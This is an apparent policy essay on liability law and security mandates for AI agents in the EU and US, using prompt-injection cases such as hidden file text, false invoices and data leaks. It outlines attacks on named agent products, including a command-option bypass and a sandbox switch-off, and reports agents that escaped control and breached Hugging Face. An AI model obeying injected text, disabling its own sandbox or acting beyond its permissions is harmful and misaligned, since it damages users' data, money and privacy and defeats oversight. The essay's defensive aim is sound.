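EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the Directive into effect. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken earlier steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Victims generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline they may have to use the old law until the new one passes.

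The old law also continues to cover products already on the market. But according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules. Agents change so often that many could come under the new rules this way.

### Three hijacked agents

Suppose first that a family asks an agent to tidy its photo collection, and hidden text in a downloaded file makes the agent delete every picture. The Directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use for work, so the family has a good claim if it can show a defect. It could point out that the agent could permanently delete thousands of files without confirmation or a recycle bin. The attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the developer's liability, and the terms of service can't exclude it.

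However, the compensation may be small. The family can recover the cost of restoring the pictures, but if it has a free backup, it has probably suffered no material loss. If the pictures can't be restored, most of the loss is sentimental, and whether the family can recover that depends on national law. If one parent also used the pictures for work, even occasionally, the Directive doesn't cover their destruction.

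In the second case, a false invoice makes an agent send €5,000 from its owner's bank account to a thief. The owner can't recover this under the Directive, because it excludes purely financial loss. She could recover lost income if a defective product had injured her, but this loss doesn't result from any injury, damaged property or destroyed data.

She would have to seek a refund from her bank or sue the developer under contract or ordinary negligence law. EU banks must normally refund unauthorised payments, but a bank could argue that she authorised the agent or was grossly negligent in giving it her login. American customers face a similar dispute. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses. Hong's *'You don't want rogue agents'* (2026) reports that the bank is also blocking outside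 agents from customer accounts.

The third agent leaks a company's confidential files, as Dana's did. The company has no claim under the Directive, which compensates only people. The Directive also excludes data for professional use, and a leak doesn't count as destruction of data. The company could sue the developer for breach of contract, subject to any liability cap it had accepted.

People whose personal details were in the files have a separate right to compensation under EU data protection law, which can cover distress. Dana's tenants would probably claim from her firm first, because it held their data and they know who it is. The firm would then have to recover the money from the developer, if its contract allowed that. Liability can therefore fall first on a company that could not change the agent's code.

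In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that might have helped in the second and third cases. It would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault in connection with an AI system had caused damage. Companies as well as individuals could have relied on it, including for financial losses where national law allowed such claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

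*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the AI Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discusses how difficult it is to divide responsibility between the companies that build and supply an AI system.

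### Who answers for injected text in the United States?

*Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, June 2026) described that question as still "wide open" when the victims are consumers. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause at work, but courts can't simply apply the same rule to AI agents because software isn't a legal person. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts should instead judge the companies that make and use AI by objective standards, such as reasonable care. Victims then wouldn't have to prove what the software "intended".

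When an attacker hijacks an agent, the developer will probably blame the attacker. American negligence law limits that defence. If a company was careless because it failed to guard against a crime, the criminal's act doesn't excuse it. Courts have applied this reasoning to landlords who left buildings open to burglars. A developer that knows strangers can plant instructions in emails would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable.

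A company's own system card could be evidence that it knew of a risk, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to publish less. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may even treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

Victims could also sue under product liability law. In many states, they must show that a reasonable alternative to the defective design existed. Dana's tenants could suggest a check on new recipients, which is easier to defend in court than a model that never obeys hidden text. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot proceed in a case about a teenager's suicide. The rule against purely financial claims wasn't an obstacle there because someone had died, but it could be one for the tenants.

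Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or whether someone else was at fault, so the law doesn't settle who pays after a prompt injection.

Two lawsuits over the break-in at Hugging Face may test how far OpenAI is responsible for its agents. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued on 29 September 2026, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" and violated California's computer crime law (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on the new rule about autonomy and wants court orders, not damages. Because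 Hugging Face hadn't sued, LASST had to show an injury of its own, and it cited the hours its staff had spent briefing people about the incident. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab faces. Neither lawsuit is likely to decide who is liable for damage caused by injected text, because no outside attacker directed the agents in the Hugging Face case.

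Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents under both civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Supporters argue that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Hawley's position conflicts with the White House and much of his own party, the Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers for damages (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

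### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a stated standard. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) proposed a law that would stop powerful software vendors from disclaiming all liability by contract, but would give a safe harbour to those that followed good practices for secure development. Congress hasn't passed such a law.

Some narrower versions exist. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain data breach claims if their security programme follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Connecticut's version protects them only from punitive damages, which courts add to punish a company. The first draft of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given AI developers a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their model.

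*Standards for Software Liability* (Dempsey, 2024) proposes combining a minimum standard with a safe harbour. A company would be liable for well-known flaws that it should have avoided, but protected from claims over subtler flaws if it had followed sound development practices. This division would suit agents. A developer could be liable for failing to limit an agent's outgoing connections or for letting it switch off its own sandbox. The developer could be protected from claims over a new kind of prompt injection if it had built the established controls and kept testing against new attacks.

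Protecting companies from liability when they meet a security standard is only as useful as the standard is strong, and a SOC 2 report would be too weak a test. Full immunity would also remove the main advantage of strict liability, because a company that met the standard would no longer pay for the harm that still occurred. Connecticut's approach avoids this by leaving ordinary compensation in place.

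Under the EU's Directive, breaking a mandatory safety rule helps the victim prove a defect, but following the rules protects a company only if the rules themselves caused the defect.

### Objections to relying on liability

Courts are slow. Ten months after the CrowdStrike outage, a judge had decided only that most of Delta's lawsuit could continue, and a fast-growing agent can change completely in that time. But companies can respond to the threat of claims before any verdict, and their insurers can respond by charging more. This works better after a few judgments, when companies and insurers can estimate what a claim is likely to cost.

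Many losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. If an attack costs 100,000 people €40 each, the total is €4 million, but hardly anyone will sue for €40. Consumer organisations in the EU can sue on behalf of a group, and the new Directive drops the old law's €500 minimum for property damage. American class actions also combine small claims, but many companies' terms require customers to bring disputes individually, before a private arbitrator. Neither system helps people who, like Dana, never notice the attack.

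Start-ups may also be unable to pay. A company with $3 million in assets can't lose more than $3 million, so a 10% chance of causing $100 million in harm costs it at most $300,000 on average. It would have no financial reason to spend $4 million on controls, even if it were liable for all the harm. Lawmakers could require start-ups to carry insurance, and victims in the EU can sometimes claim from the model's maker instead. The Directive also lets countries set up compensation schemes, which help victims but don't by themselves make developers more careful.

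Liability could discourage volunteers from publishing open-source software. The Directive therefore exempts non-commercial free software, as the Cyber Resilience Act does, and puts the liability on companies that build it into their products. Someone harmed by the free version of OpenClaw would have no claim under the Directive against the volunteers who wrote it.

The objection about unsettled standards is harder to answer. Engineers disagree about how well an agent should resist prompt injection, so a judge may have to decide after an attack what the developer should have done before it. By then, almost any missing control looks obvious. But many cases won't depend on that disagreement. The family with the deleted photographs only has to prove that the agent shouldn't have been able to delete everything permanently, which software has guarded against with recycle bins for decades. It doesn't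 have to prove that a better model would have ignored the hidden text.

Research on other industries suggests that the effect of liability depends on how much of it companies face. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, 1993) found that American manufacturers with higher liability costs generally invested more in product research, until the costs became very high. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) studied a surge in lawsuits against companies that supplied materials for medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, even though the suppliers bore most of the new risk. Neither study concerns software, but agent start-ups depend on a few model makers much as implant makers depended on those suppliers. If model makers faced large claims over their customers' products, they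 might stop supplying models for the riskier products, including some that would do more good than harm.

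## Do security mandates work, and what should one for agents say?

Governments and industries have imposed security rules on other products for about 20 years, so lawmakers considering rules for agents can look at some results. Most of the research measures how many companies comply with a rule. Very little measures whether criminals then break into fewer systems or steal less. The difference matters because a company can comply fully with a rule that stops no attacks.

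### The UK ban on default passwords

Britain's ban on shared default passwords, part of its law on connected products, took effect on 29 April 2024. It ought to be one of the easiest security rules to make work, because it targets a single well-understood attack. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices by trying common default passwords. *Best Practices for IoT Security* (2020) judged that California's similar rule was fairly easy to implement, needed little maintenance and protected adequately against such attacks.

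Many makers complied before they had to. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey that Britain's technology department (DSIT) commissioned before the ban began, found that 17 of 33 makers already met the password rule for all their products. The true share may have been lower, because the researchers had identified 394 makers and some refused to take part for fear of exposing their failings.

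The same law requires makers to publish a way for outsiders to report flaws, which researchers can check from a maker's website. Every year since 2018, Panesar, Neve and colleagues have counted the makers that do so. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (2026) reports that the share rose from 24.0% in 2023 to 35.6% in 2024, the year the law took effect, and 40.5% in 2025. The 2023 figure was unusually low because the team had just enlarged its sample, so the rise since then overstates the law's effect. The share rose by about 4.4 percentage points a year between 2018 and 2022, and by about 4.5 between 2022 and 2025.

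A narrower count gives better evidence. British law also requires makers to say when they will respond to a report, and the share of makers that published both a policy and a timeline more than doubled in 2024. Some policies mention the law by name.

Panesar and colleagues also checked the makers of popular products at large retailers. Between 2024 and 2025, the share with a disclosure policy rose from 73% to 86% in Britain. It rose more in the United States, from 45% to 77%, although the country has no comparable national law. Something other than the law may have caused most of the change, or the British law may have led makers to adopt policies in America too, since they have little reason to run a reporting system for one country only. Schneier argued in *The UK Bans Default Passwords* (2024) that such rules benefit people everywhere. If he is right, comparing countries will understate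 the law's effect.

Default passwords may already be rare on popular devices. van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026), in *Am I Just Dumb?*, found no shared default password on six bestselling devices in the Netherlands. They then asked 28 people to follow official advice to change a default password. In 50 sessions, participants found the password for their online account instead, and in 49 of them they wrongly concluded that they had followed the advice. The researchers have no earlier measurements of the same devices, so they can't attribute the absence of shared defaults to any law. But the experiment is a good argument for requiring manufacturers to remove a weakness instead of telling users to look for it.

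None of these studies shows that criminals took over fewer devices. The *Delivery Report 2025/26* from OPSS, the regulator that enforces the law, describes more than 100 product assessments and over 200 checks of disclosure policies, but gives no figures on attacks. According to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026), the government was still gathering views for its first review of the law in August.

### Payment cards and medical devices

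Businesses that accept payment cards must follow a security standard called PCI DSS, which the card companies impose by contract through the banks. Large merchants need an on-site audit, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire and pass a remote scan every three months.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scans by building an online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a remote scanner could have detected. They hired six scanning services, which charged between $250 and $2,995 a year. All six certified the shop while it still had major flaws, some even after detecting a flaw that should have meant automatic failure. The team then ran a light check on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them.

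Large audited companies can fail too. The retailer Target was officially compliant in 2013 when thieves stole the details of 40 million cards. Verizon, which investigates card thefts, reported in 2015 that no breached company it had investigated was fully compliant at the time of the breach. This is weak evidence for the standard, because an investigator who looks hard enough will find a violation almost anywhere. Rahaman and colleagues found at least one on 94% of the sites they checked. Neither source compares thefts from compliant and non-compliant businesses, so they don't show how much crime the standard prevents.

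The United States has a stricter rule for medical devices. Since 2023, a company that wants to sell a new internet-connected device has had to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a software bill of materials. The agency can refuse an application that lacks them, so companies can't easily ignore the rule. But no published study seems to have compared attacks on devices approved before and after the rule took effect. Hospitals also keep many devices for ten years or more, so any benefit will take time to appear.

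### Laws that require companies to reveal breaches

The best evidence about harm comes from US laws that require companies to notify people whose personal data they lose. By the end of 2009, 45 states had passed such a law. Because they did so in different years, researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. They used victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, grouped by state and half-year into 800 observations, and controlled for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country.

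Counting breaches would have been simpler but misleading. Romanosky and colleagues explain that a disclosure law makes companies reveal breaches they would once have kept quiet, so the number of reported breaches rises even if security improves. The same problem will affect the attack reports that the Cyber Resilience Act now requires, so an increase in reports about agents next year would not prove that agents have become less secure.

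The 6.1% doesn't measure better engineering alone. Some companies may have improved their security to avoid an embarrassing letter to customers, but some customers may also have protected themselves after receiving one, for example by freezing their credit.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2022) found that the effect of these laws depends on what they require. It compared each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of other states. A duty to notify state regulators cut reports of identity theft by about 10%, while a basic duty to inform consumers had little effect. Laws that made companies disclose even low-risk breaches raised reports by 4%. This may be because people ignore notices when they get too many, or because notices prompt victims to report thefts they would otherwise have missed.

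*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still calls the effectiveness of these laws far from settled. The estimates suggest a modest benefit at best, and they concern a disclosure rule, which doesn't specify which controls companies must build.

### The voluntary alternative

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, launched its Secure by Design pledge in May 2024. Sixty-eight software companies signed at the launch, and many more joined later. They promised a good-faith effort to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, including reducing default passwords, increasing the use of multi-factor authentication, and publishing a policy for receiving reports of flaws.

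The pledge has some advantages over a law. CISA could start it without waiting for Congress, and companies could choose how to make progress. But they report their own progress and face no penalty under the pledge for making none. The companies that signed were probably more interested in security than those that didn't, so even good results wouldn't prove that the pledge caused them.

Britain began with a voluntary code of practice for connected devices in 2018. Four years later, only 27% of the makers in Panesar and colleagues' worldwide sample gave people a way to report flaws. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The UK PSTI Act Comes Into Effect* reports that the government decided it had to mandate even the most basic principles. Many makers said they would rather be regulated than compete on security. That preference makes sense if each feared losing business to competitors that skipped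 the security work.

### Three kinds of rule, tested on real failures

A mandate for agents could require every product to have specific controls, such as a sandbox for running the agent's code and a default block on outbound connections. It could instead set a performance level, such as a limit on the share of attacks that hijack the agent in a specified test. Or it could require a process in which the developer assesses risks, has outsiders test the product, and discloses and patches flaws.

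The table applies each rule to failures in OpenClaw and in the two products that IBM's researchers attacked. It assumes that the rule covered the product and that the developer followed it.

| Failure | Would a sandbox with blocked connections have prevented it? | Would a maximum hijacking rate? | Would risk assessment, outside testing and patching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub assistant recommends a bad fix | No | Sometimes | Only if testers tried this attack |
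| GitHub assistant exposes other customers' projects | Yes, if the sandbox also blocked internal storage | Sometimes | Probably |
| Agent builder lets customers take over its environment | Largely | No, since customers could run code without the model | Probably |
| One-click takeover of OpenClaw | Only if a stolen token couldn't switch the sandbox off | No, since the attack didn't involve the model | Probably, if testing came before release |
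| Malicious OpenClaw skills | No, but it would have limited the damage | Sometimes | Partly, by catching known malware |

The sandbox rule works well against the worst failures, but its wording matters. The agent builder already ran customers' code in a container that its developer could have called a sandbox, even though it allowed connections to any address. The GitHub assistant would have satisfied a rule that agents run only approved commands. Its developers had banned an option that lets the file-search command "find" start other programs, but they overlooked a similar option that asks for confirmation first. Eykholt and colleagues supplied the confirmation.

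A better rule would require the sandbox to stop code run by the agent from contacting an unlisted address, reading another customer's data or changing its own limits. A company could still put a risky address on the list, as Google did with Antigravity, and comply without becoming much safer. This kind of rule should stay relevant for a long time, because engineers have isolated untrusted code for decades, whereas a rule that named a particular sandboxing product might be out of date in a few years.

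A maximum hijacking rate would let developers choose how to meet it. But a company could pass by training its model on known attacks, even if the model remained vulnerable to new ones. In CAISI's early tests, new attacks worked far more often than known ones. Testers could keep their attacks secret and replace them often, though scores from different years would then be hard to compare. A fixed limit would also become outdated faster than the other rules, because models and attacks change within months.

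Verifying a low success rate also takes many attempts. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a tester who sees no successes can't conclude that the rate is zero. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a success, and to be as confident that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000. Even then, the result applies only to attacks like the ones the tester used.

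A regulator could set a different performance test that avoids most of these problems. Testers would bypass the model and send the commands an attacker would want directly to the surrounding code. If the developer says that the agent can't send files to new addresses, the testers would try to make the code send a file to one. The product would pass if the code blocked the attempt, even if the model is easy to manipulate. This test would probably have exposed the weak isolation in both products that IBM attacked, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on a standard set of prompt injections. However, a developer could pass by promising very little, so the rule would also need to list the minimum set of actions the code must block.

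A process rule can cover failures that lawmakers did not foresee, but it is also the easiest kind of rule to satisfy on paper. Internal reviews had missed the flaws in both of IBM's targets, and the GitHub assistant's team could have listed the user's tag as a security control in a risk assessment. Outside testing is harder to fake if the testers are competent and the developer has to fix what they find. A duty to test against current attacks does not go out of date, but because the standard keeps changing, a regulator may struggle to prove that a company has tested too little.

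### Objections and replies

One objection to mandates is that lawmakers can't demand a solution that doesn't exist. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, agrees that nobody knows how to secure agents completely. He describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. A mandate can require those limits without requiring developers to eliminate prompt injection. The objection still applies when the harmful action looks like ordinary work. A sandbox would not have stopped the theft from Dana's firm. A check on new recipients would have, but a law requiring one in every assistant would also interrupt many legitimate emails.

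Rules can also favour large companies, because much of the cost of complying doesn't depend on a company's size. If an outside assessment costs €100,000, a start-up with €1 million in revenue spends a tenth of its revenue on it, while OpenAI or Google would spend a negligible share. In the DSIT survey, 21 of 31 makers had taken or planned to take legal advice about the British law, and 16 had arranged or planned outside testing. Some of the makers who asked for regulation may also have expected it to hurt smaller rivals.

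But the makers surveyed found most of the security requirements straightforward. They had more trouble working out which products the law covered, what to write in the compliance statement, and what to do with existing stock. Lawmakers can reduce those problems by writing clearer rules and giving more notice. It would make sense to base the duties on how many people use an agent and what it can access. Exempting every small developer would be a mistake, since even a weekend project can spread as fast as OpenClaw did. Volunteers who publish free software could still have lighter duties, as they do in the EU.

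The payment-card scans are strong evidence for the complaint that compliance turns into paperwork. In a smaller example from connected devices, the appliance maker Tefal printed a link to its disclosure policy in product manuals, but Panesar and colleagues found in 2025 that the link no longer worked. These cases mainly show that someone has to check the people who assess compliance. A regulator could copy Rahaman and colleagues' method by giving every would-be assessor an agent with planted flaws. Any assessor that certified the agent would lose its licence.

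Agents also change faster than assessors can assess them. A quarterly scan of a product that changes every day examines roughly one version in 90. Before each release, developers can automatically test whether the sandbox still blocks unlisted addresses. An outside assessor would then need to return only when the developer changes the sandbox or gives the agent access to something new. Automatic tests work less well for resistance to prompt injection, because testing a new model may require skilled people to devise new attacks, so a certificate of resistance would often be out of date by the time a customer read it.

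### Would ready-made components help more?

Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to supply ready-made secure components instead of calling for "secure development". They observe that developers now often leave security to the model, through vague prompts, or to users who can't fully judge the risks.

The interviews with IBM developers support this argument, since many of the developers complained of engineering costs and a lack of mature controls. A shared component would reduce both problems. If a good sandbox costs $1 million to build and 200 start-ups use it, each start-up's share is $5,000, plus the work of fitting it to its product. A legal duty alone would give those start-ups a reason to build a sandbox, but they would still need the skill to build a good one.

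However, components don't help if developers leave them switched off, as Nanobot's developers did with its sandbox. Free components also wouldn't remove the competing business priorities that some of the IBM developers described. A mandate could require developers to ship the protection switched on, and good components would make it affordable for small companies to comply.

The two approaches would conflict if a law made every company document its own development process in detail, because a small team might then spend its time on paperwork instead of installing a better sandbox. A law could avoid this by accepting the component maker's test results and requiring each developer to prove only that it had installed and configured the component correctly.

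A flaw in a shared component can affect every product that uses it. Attackers exploited this when they put a backdoor into LiteLLM. Developers also still have to write rules for what each product's agent may access, because no shared component can set them. Eykholt and colleagues recommend that these permissions depend on the user, the task and the sensitivity of the data.

### What lawmakers could require now

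Several duties rest on engineering that developers already know how to do:

- Run any code that the agent writes or downloads in a sandbox, and block its outbound connections except to listed addresses.
- Give the agent its own limited credentials instead of the user's full login.
- Prevent the agent, and anything it reads, from changing its security settings.
- Record every tool call, so that a customer can find out what happened after an attack.
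- Ship these protections switched on.
- Have outsiders attack the product before release, accept reports of flaws, and fix serious ones by a deadline.

Even these duties need some exceptions. A browsing agent has to open pages its developer has never heard of, so a strict list of allowed addresses would make it useless. The rule could apply to the code the agent runs but let its browser visit other sites, with separate limits on the accounts it can use there. People who build their own agents may also have good reasons to switch a protection off. A rule about defaults lets them do so while protecting the larger number of people who never change the settings.

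Lawmakers should wait to set a maximum hijacking rate until testers can agree on attacks that predict what happens outside the test. They should also wait to impose a general duty to track where data came from, since nobody has yet made that work well for an assistant with open-ended tasks. In the meantime, they could require developers to publish their injection test results, along with the version tested, the number of attempts and who devised the attacks. Buyers could then compare products more easily, and researchers could find out which tests are good enough to base a limit on. For actual attacks, Kesari's results support reports to a regulator, with a threshold that excludes trivial cases.

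Before a mandate starts, regulators should also plan how to measure whether it works. Researchers could estimate the effect of breach-notification laws because states adopted them at different times. The Cyber Resilience Act's product requirements take effect throughout the EU on the same day in December 2027, which rules out that comparison. But the Act generally covers installed agents and leaves out those that people use only through a website. Researchers could attack a sample of both kinds before the deadline and again a year later. If the installed agents improved much more, that would be better evidence that the Act works than a count of certificates, although companies that sell both kinds would probably improve them together.
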